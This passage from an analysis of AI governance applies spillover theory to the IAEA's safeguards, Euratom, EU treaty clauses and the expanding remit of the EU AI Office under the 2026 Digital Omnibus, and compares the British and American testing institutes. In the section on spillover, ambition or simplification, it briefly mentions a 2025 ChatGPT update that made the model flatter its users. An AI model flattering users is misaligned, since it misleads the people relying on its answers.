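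This is mostly build-up, because Euratom gained authority within nuclear power. One could also call it a small spillover from radiation protection into reactor engineering, depending on whether reactor safety counts as a separate subject. The judges decided that it didn't. Judges could reason the same way about an AI body. If its treaty required it to protect the public from dangerous models, they might find that this included the security of the data centres where companies store those models, even if the founders had meant to leave security to national governments.

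### How the nuclear inspectors gained access

The International Atomic Energy Agency was also founded in 1957. It promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy and checks that countries do not divert civilian material to weapons. Belfield and others take these checks, called safeguards, as a model for AI.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards at first applied to single items. A country that bought a reactor from the United States might agree to inspections of that reactor and its fuel, while a second reactor built without foreign help stayed outside the agreement. The Agency's first rules, in 1961, covered only reactors below 100 megawatts of heat output. By 1968 it had extended them to large reactors and to the plants that make and reprocess fuel.

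The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, extended safeguards from individual facilities to all the nuclear material in the peaceful activities of members without nuclear weapons. The inspectors worked rather like auditors. Suppose, with invented figures, that a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships 280 kg. It should have 520 kg left. If inspectors measure only 512 kg, 8 kg is missing, which is the amount the Agency treats as enough for a bomb.

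That method can't reveal a plant that was never in the accounts. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted these inspections. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors working under a UN Security Council resolution discovered that it had been secretly working on uranium enrichment for weapons. Some of this work took place at Tuwaitha, where the Agency's inspectors had regularly checked the declared buildings but had no routine right to look in the others.

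In 1992 the Agency's governing board confirmed that it could ask for special inspections at undeclared places. North Korea refused such a request the following year. In 1997 the board approved a model Additional Protocol, an optional further agreement. Countries that accept it must report much more, including uranium mines, fuel-cycle research that involves no nuclear material, and the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit other locations at a day's notice, or other buildings on a site they are already inspecting at two hours' notice. They can also wipe surfaces to check for traces of undeclared material.

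In Schmitter's terms this was build-up, because the Agency could now demand more information and enter more places but was still checking whether civilian nuclear programmes were hiding military ones. The change fits his view that members reconsider a body's powers after it has failed them. Even after a failure as clear as the one in Iraq, the members took six years to agree on the model text.

The new authority was also uneven. More than 140 countries have brought the protocol into force, but nobody can make the others sign. Iran applied it from 2003 to 2006 and again from 2016 to 2021, stopping both times during disputes over its nuclear programme. Both stoppages were spill-back, though the protocol remained in force elsewhere.

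The Agency's members often sent related problems to other bodies. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, exporting countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. When governments negotiated a ban on nuclear tests in the 1990s, they created a separate organisation to detect explosions and put it in Vienna, where the Agency is based. Its job overlaps with the Agency's in purpose and expertise, so it is a clear example of spill-around.

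The reference body could follow much the same path. It would begin with registered training runs, and then inspectors or a whistleblower might expose a large unregistered one. Members would then have reason to let the body visit undeclared data centres and collect records from chipmakers, much as the Additional Protocol covers makers of centrifuge parts. Belfield proposes a similar progression for national regulators. Companies would first give notice of a run, then submit a risk assessment, and perhaps eventually need approval before starting. Each step would give regulators more authority over the same activity.

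The nuclear case also suggests how slow this can be. Thirty-six years passed between the Agency's first inspection rules and the Additional Protocol, far longer than a compute threshold is likely to stay useful.

### Clauses that hold or loosen a remit

Founders who worry about expansion can try to prevent it in the treaty. The nuclear and European treaties of the 1950s offer four examples.

| Clause | What it lets members add | Who has to agree |
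|---|---|---|
| Coal and steel treaty, Article 95 | Measures the treaty had not foreseen, and limited changes to the High Authority's powers, for coal and steel only | For a measure, the High Authority and all the ministers; for a change of powers, the High Authority, five-sixths of the ministers, the Court and a large majority of the Assembly |
| Economic Community treaty, Article 235 | Powers the treaty had left out, if the Community needed them for its aims in running the common market | All the ministers, on a proposal from the Commission and after consulting the Assembly |
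| Euratom treaty, Article 203 | Powers the treaty had left out, if Euratom needed them for its aims | The same as under Article 235 |
| Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency, Article XVIII | Any amendment | Two-thirds of the members voting at the General Conference, then ratification by two-thirds of all members |

Article 95 let the six member states adjust the coal and steel regime without negotiating a new treaty, and they used it for miners' retraining and coal subsidies. But the clause applied only to the Community's aims in coal and steel, so they could not have used it to add oil. The Court also had to approve any change to the High Authority's powers, and it rejected the cartel amendment.

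The members used Article 235 far more widely. It mattered little until October 1972, when government leaders meeting in Paris agreed to make the fullest use of it. Ministers then relied on it for environmental laws and a regional development fund, years before the treaty mentioned either subject. Every government had a veto, so they all consented to this growth. Later governments may have regretted some of it, but repealing a measure also required agreement.

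Courts have limited the use of the clause. In 1996 the Court advised that the Community could not use it to join the European Convention on Human Rights, because a change of such constitutional importance would need a treaty amendment. In 2009 the German constitutional court ruled that Germany's government may vote for a measure under the clause only after parliament has passed a law approving it.

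Article 203 is the most instructive of the four because the same six governments signed it on the same day as Article 235, in almost the same words. Euratom still did not grow beyond nuclear matters. Ministers could connect many subjects to the Economic Community's aims, which included raising living standards and bringing its member states closer together, whereas Euratom's aim was the rapid growth of nuclear industries. The governments also wanted more from the common market than from joint nuclear policy, and this probably mattered at least as much as the wording.

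The nuclear Agency's amendment rule seems to make change difficult. A member that dislikes an amendment may leave but can't stop the others from adopting it. Even so, only three amendments had taken effect by 2025, all concerning who sits on the governing board. Another, approved in 1999 to enlarge the board, still lacked the ratifications it needed more than twenty-five years later.

Yet the Agency's authority grew a great deal over the same period, because its statute had always allowed it to apply safeguards when states asked for them. Members could increase its powers through the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Additional Protocol without amending the statute. An AI treaty with a strict amendment rule would have the same gap if it let the inspectorate accept tasks under other agreements. Founders could close the gap by requiring every member to approve each new task, but this would make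 repairs after a failure just as hard.

A clause can thus stop an agency's staff, or a majority of its members, from adding subjects that one government opposes, but it can't stop governments that all want to expand the agency or set up a sister agency. It also gives only limited protection against judges who interpret the original task broadly, as Euratom's members found in 2002. Without a court, members would argue among themselves about what the treaty means, and the most powerful would usually have the most influence.

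If the founders wanted the reference body to stay narrow, the wording of its aim would again matter more than whether its treaty had a clause like Article 235. A unanimity clause tied to "oversight of registered training runs" would help them update the rules as the threshold went out of date, but the same clause tied to "safe AI" could support a measure on almost anything if every member agreed.

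### How far these cases support a base rate

None of the three main cases in this section, the labour, Euratom and Vienna agencies, clearly took on a new subject with binding authority. That seems to support Schmitter, but three cases are weak evidence of how often spillover happens. If 30 percent of all technical agencies eventually spilled over, three picked at random would still include no spillover about a third of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34). Ruling out a rate of 10 percent with 95 percent confidence would require 29 randomly chosen agencies without a single spillover.

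These cases were not chosen at random either. People who write about AI governance cite the nuclear Agency because it carries out inspections, and neofunctionalists studied the ILO because it gave unions and employers a vote. The theory's best-known test outside Europe covers only the ILO. Haas had planned to compare it with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, but according to Ruggie and his co-authors, he dropped the second study because his young son developed bronchitis during the winter in Geneva and the family went home early.

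The two nuclear agencies are also not independent cases. They began in the same year, dealt with the same materials and had members in common. Both also faced governments determined to keep weapons programmes secret. If military secrecy kept them narrow, they count as one observation, though a relevant one for frontier AI.

Other examples would give a different impression. Ruggie and colleagues report that most areas of cooperation that Haas examined stayed encapsulated. But in his encyclopedia article, Haas listed organisations whose first tasks had proved insufficient and had led to unplanned growth, though within restricted fields. They included NATO and the agency that coordinated postwar European recovery. The International Maritime Organization at first dealt mainly with the safety of ships. After the tanker *Torrey Canyon* spilled its oil off Cornwall in 1967, the organisation also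 became the main forum for rules on pollution from ships. This widened its remit, but it was not spillover by Schmitter's definition because national governments still enforce those rules.

The political scientist Walter Mattli thinks several of Haas's insights apply well beyond Europe, though he finds methodological weaknesses in some of the later theorising. A proper base rate for how often technical agencies take on new subjects or gain binding authority would require a list of every such agency that states founded in some period, including those that have since closed. Researchers would have to define "new subject" and "binding authority" before looking at what each agency became. Schmitter's hundreds or thousands of organisations would be enough for such a study, but his claim about what normally happens to them comes from his theory.

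Encapsulation is still the more reasonable starting assumption for a frontier-AI body, because its remit would widen only if governments acted. The nuclear record better supports a narrower expectation, that an inspectorate which misses something dangerous is more likely to be given powers to search than a new subject to oversee. Even that rests mainly on one discovery in one country, made by inspectors acting under a Security Council resolution after a war.

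## What has happened to the remits of the AI bodies that exist?

The European Union's AI Office has gained authority since it opened in 2024, while the institutes that test frontier models in Britain and the United States dropped some subjects from their remits in 2025. The AI Office comes closest to the reference body, because it can demand information from developers, test their models and fine them. The two national institutes need the companies' consent to test their models.

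### From uses to models

The reference body would start with models and might come under pressure to deal with their uses, whereas the EU started with uses. In April 2021 the Commission proposed an AI Act that sorted AI systems by what people would use them for. It would have banned a few uses, put strict duties on risky ones such as screening job applicants, and left most others alone. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) explains that a general-purpose model is hard to place in such a scheme because it has no fixed purpose.

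The gap mattered because companies were starting to build products on other companies' models. Suppose a small firm sells a hiring tool built on a large model, and the model rates women's applications lower than men's. The 2021 proposal would have put the duty to prevent this mainly on the small firm, which could not see the training data or retrain the model.

ChatGPT made the problem hard to ignore. OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022, and by January it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted its own version of the AI Act, which included duties for developers of the underlying models. Gstrein and colleagues cite a parliamentary adviser, Kai Zenner, who explained that Parliament wanted developers to deal with faults such as language bias early, whatever product the model ended up in.

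France, Germany, Italy and Spain resisted Parliament's text in autumn 2023. France and Germany hoped that their young developers, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, would catch up with the American ones. The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023 after 36 hours of talks, and the final act regulates general-purpose models as a separate category.

This was a functional link, since the EU could not make its rules on uses work well without rules on models. But legislators found the gap while they were still drafting the law, before any joint institution had tried and failed to apply it. The six governments did something similar in the transitional convention of 1951, which provided for several problems in advance.

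### What the Office can do to a developer

The Commission created the AI Office inside its own administration in January 2024. The AI Act gives the Commission the sole right to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, which it does through the Office. Developers must document these models and inform the companies that build on them, but free, open-source models are exempt unless they pose "systemic risk". Developers of models with systemic risk also have heavier duties. The act presumes such risk when training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of Belfield's threshold.

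The Commission can change that figure itself, unless Parliament or the ministers object within three months. It can also place a model below the threshold in the stricter group if the model is equally capable. The EU can therefore partly deal with an outdated threshold without a new treaty or law.

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Office could not enforce them for another year. Its power to monitor developers began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 89*. It may now demand documents, test a model directly, order the developer to reduce a risk and, as a last resort, have the model taken off the EU market. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $40 billion in revenue could be fined up to $1.2 billion, slightly more than the projected cost of 2026's leading training run.

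The Office cannot halt a training run, which makes it weaker than the reference body in one important way. The act covers only models that companies put on the EU market.

The EU AI Office also has a much broader remit. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists more than 125 staff in six units, including one for health and life sciences and one called "AI for Societal Good". The Office polices AI and also promotes it, through a strategy to spread its use among smaller firms and a programme that covers 14 industrial sectors. None of this is spillover, because promotion was part of the Office's job from the start.

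### The 2026 amendment

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a single law to amend the AI Act and some related rules. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks such laws, dates the provisional deal between Parliament and the member governments to 7 May 2026. Parliament voted for the law on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and Digital Policy Alert dates the ministers' final approval to 29 June. The law entered into force on 27 July, just over eight months after the proposal.

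EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, carries the adopted text, and it does extend the Office's authority. Since 2 August 2026 the Office alone has enforced the AI Act for two groups of AI systems:

- Systems built on a general-purpose model, if the same company developed both, or if the two developers belong to the same corporate group.
- Systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine, meaning one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, or that are such a service themselves.

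The first of these is only partly new. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 75 Mutual Assistance, Market Surveillance and Control of General-Purpose AI Systems* reproduces the 2024 wording, which already let the Office supervise a system if the same developer had made the underlying model. The omnibus made that power exclusive and extended it to corporate groups. The second is new, and it covers AI unrelated to general-purpose models. For example, if a social network trained its own specialised program to choose which advertisements to show, the Office would supervise that program.

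| AI product | Who supervised it under the 2024 text | Who supervises it since August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A general-purpose model | AI Office | AI Office |
| The developer's own chatbot, built on that model | AI Office and national authorities | AI Office alone |
| A hiring tool that an unrelated firm builds on the model | National authorities | National authorities |
| A program that chooses advertisements on a very large platform | National authorities | AI Office alone |
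| A diagnostic device that the model's developer builds itself | AI Office and national authorities, on a literal reading | National authorities |

The last row reflects a list of exceptions. National authorities remain responsible for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices, lifts and toys. The same applies to AI in critical infrastructure and the courts, and to systems provided by police forces, border authorities and, in most cases, financial institutions. The 2024 paragraph had no such list, so the amendment removed some subjects from the Office's remit and added others. Hospitals and banks stayed with their own regulators, although they might seem the sectors most likely to be drawn in by a general-purpose technology.

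Customers also mostly stayed outside the Office's authority. If an employer uses the developer's own hiring tool, the Office supervises the developer and a national authority supervises the employer.

The omnibus also set out how the Office may investigate AI systems. Its officials can enter a company's premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. A company that refuses to cooperate faces a penalty of up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. The company with $40 billion in revenue would owe up to about $5.5 million a day, so it could refuse for 200 days before the penalties equalled the cost of the training run. The maximum fine for misleading answers is 1 percent of annual turnover or €7.5 million, whichever is higher. The coal and steel treaty set the same 1 percent rate in 1951.

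The right of entry applies only to premises in the EU and to investigations of AI systems. The act's rules on models let regulators obtain documents and run tests, but give them no equivalent right to enter buildings. An inspector could therefore enter a developer's Dublin office to examine its chatbot, but not the Texas data centre where the company trained the model. Entry to that data centre would be the reference body's central power.

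The Office has little to enforce under its new authority for now. The omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Until then the Office will mainly apply the bans and the transparency duties, such as telling people they are talking to a machine. From December 2027 it will have to judge whether a developer's own hiring or exam-marking tool meets the act's standards on issues such as bias. That will bring it closer to employment and education policy than anything it does now.

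### Spillover, ambition or simplification?

The preamble to the omnibus justifies the first extension by the need for "coherence, clarity and effectiveness" and by the reach and impact of the systems concerned. For platforms, the argument is that the Commission already supervises the largest ones under the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online content, so one authority could apply both laws to the same company.

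This is a functional argument, but the link it describes is weak. The Office could supervise models if national authorities supervised chatbots, and it still does so when the model and the product come from different companies, as with the hiring tool in the table. Splitting the work would have slowed supervision. When OpenAI's update made ChatGPT flatter its users in 2025, the fault lay in the model but appeared in the product. Under divided supervision, the Office might have examined the model while up to 27 national authorities examined the chatbot. Like the frontier break in rail tariffs, this would have made the joint task harder but not impossible.

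The Commission's ambition is a more promising explanation, since the Commission drafted the proposal and received the powers. Heidebrecht's peer-reviewed article *Digital Policy as a Driver of Integration* (2025) traces how the Commission's power grew in two earlier cases. He measures that power by breadth and depth, which correspond closely to Schmitter's scope and level. In his account, the Commission presented the regulation of large platforms as a defence of European values and "digital sovereignty", and won a central role in enforcing the Digital Services Act. Governments were receptive because separate national laws in Germany and France had proved inadequate and national enforcement of the EU's data protection law had suffered from bottlenecks.

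Heidebrecht thinks such growth is more likely when the Commission already has powers in the field, when a subject cuts across sectors, and when the public pays it little attention or likes the idea. The platform clause in the omnibus fits the first condition almost exactly, because the preamble bases the new power on an older one.

His evidence has limits. The article doesn't examine the AI Act, and he finished it before the Commission proposed the omnibus. He chose platform regulation as a "most likely case" for spillover, so finding it there does little to confirm the theory. His six interviewees were three advisers in the European Parliament, a former member of the Parliament, an adviser to a European party and a Commission analyst. None represented a national government, although he used governments' published positions.

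Heidebrecht's other case supports the rival view. In 2020 the EU agreed to borrow jointly for a recovery fund of more than €670 billion and to reserve a fifth of it for digital projects. The Commission gained considerable influence over national spending, but Heidebrecht attributes this mainly to a compromise among political leaders. The breakthrough came when Germany decided to back France's plan for grants, and Austria, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden obtained stricter conditions in return.

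An intergovernmentalist could read the omnibus in the same way. Many governments had been slow to set up their national AI authorities, as the preamble acknowledges, so some were handing over work they had not yet begun. They kept that work for the police, borders, courts, infrastructure and banks, much as Hoffmann expected governments to guard the matters most central to the state. France and Germany also followed their interests, wanting strong EU rules for platforms, most of which were American, but resisting rules for models when they had their own developers to protect.

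The Commission proposed making the date for the high-risk rules depend on whether technical standards were ready, which would have left it some control over timing. Parliament and the ministers rejected this and wrote fixed dates into the law, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

The remaining explanation is deregulation. Central supervision is one way to simplify, since a company has fewer forms to file with one supervisor than with 27. Civil-society groups such as European Digital Rights attacked the Commission's wider package of digital reforms as a rollback of people's rights. The AI part of the package postponed the strictest duties, softened the requirement to train staff in AI and moved AI in machinery out of most of the act and into machinery law. But the same law also banned AI tools that make sexual images of real people without their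 consent and gave the Office stronger enforcement powers, so it was not purely deregulatory.

Simplification explains the omnibus best, because it accounts for both the delays and the single supervisor, whereas spillover accounts only for the supervisor. The omnibus could also have simplified supervision by making one country's authority responsible for each company. The Commission's interest probably explains why it gave more work to the Commission's own Office instead. The functional link was an argument for giving the Office this work, but it did not compel anyone to do so.

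In Schmitter's terms, the result is mostly build-up. The AI Act already applied to chatbots and to AI on platforms, so the EU as a whole gained no new area to regulate. It took over enforcement that national authorities would otherwise have shared or done alone. For the Office alone, the platform clause is a small spillover, because it extended the Office's authority to AI it had not covered before.

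### What the EU already had

The omnibus was easier to pass than any change to an international treaty. The Commission has the right to propose laws, so it did not have to wait for a government to raise the idea. The legal basis was the treaty article on harmonising the single market, which lets ministers decide by qualified majority, normally 55 percent of member states with 65 percent of the population. No single government could therefore block the law. The founders of a global AI body, especially the United States and China, would be unlikely to accept such a voting rule.

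The EU also had a court. If the Office wants to search a building, a national judge may check that the search is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but only the Court of Justice can decide whether the Office's decision was lawful. The coal and steel treaty similarly protected the High Authority's decisions. Without such a court, American and Chinese companies could each ask judges in their own country to review an international inspectorate's orders.

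Finally, the EU had a single market of about 450 million people, and a developer that ignored the Office could lose access to it. The reference body would have no market of its own, so its orders would work only if members enforced them or withheld chips from members that didn't.

Even with these advantages, the Office received only a modest extension of its remit, with many exceptions. It also lacks the legal personality and protected budget that a separate agency would have, as Graux, Garstka and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*, a study for the European Parliament. They doubt that the Office can act independently inside the Commission, and they found that its role overlaps with those of data protection and market authorities. The omnibus partly addressed these concerns by requiring the Commission to give the Office adequate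 resources, without specifying an amount.

### The British and American institutes

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models. Its early plans included testing for dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons, and for harms to society, such as biased outputs. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government said it would concentrate on serious risks to security and would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

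The institute's remit is broader than its new name suggests. It kept its work on chemical and biological weapons and cyber-attacks, and formed a team with the Home Office to study how criminals use AI, for example to commit fraud or create images of child abuse. In July 2025 it announced a £15 million fund for research on keeping advanced AI under human control. Although it has dropped some subjects and taken up others, it still has no authority over companies and tests models with developers' permission.

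The US AI Safety Institute opened within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their models before release. The Trump administration revoked the order, and on 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He said that national security had been used as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and that innovators would no longer be held back.

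The centre's new remit put security and competition first. It makes voluntary testing agreements with companies and looks for risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. It also examines foreign AI systems, and in September 2025 it published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It is also meant to defend American companies against what the administration considers burdensome foreign regulation, which puts it in conflict with the kind of authority the EU's AI Office exercises.

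In both countries a minister could change the institute's remit by announcement because no statute defined it. Political priorities drove the changes, and neither institute had first found its remit too small for its job. Since these are national bodies, the cases don't test spillover directly. They do show that wide use of AI doesn't by itself keep a testing body working on bias, speech and other social questions, because both governments removed those subjects while the use of AI was growing quickly.

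The AI Office's remit would be harder to narrow in this way because its powers are set out in a regulation. The Commission would need the agreement of Parliament and a qualified majority of governments to remove them, although it could still understaff the Office or leave its powers unused.

### The network of institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes is the only one of these bodies that connects governments inside and outside Europe. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They agreed to work together on testing models, assessing risks and detecting AI-generated content. They have since run joint tests, for example of whether a model's safeguards work equally well in different languages.

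In December 2025 the network's members dropped "safety" from its name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes what they were already doing, which is comparing methods and publishing results. The network has never had any authority, so it can't require a company to submit a model or a government to act on a test. Its scope has also hardly changed, which makes it a clear case of encapsulation so far.

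This is partly because the network includes both the EU, which can fine American developers, and the United States, which has told its own centre to resist foreign rules on those developers. Agreeing on how to measure a model is probably the largest task the two can share.
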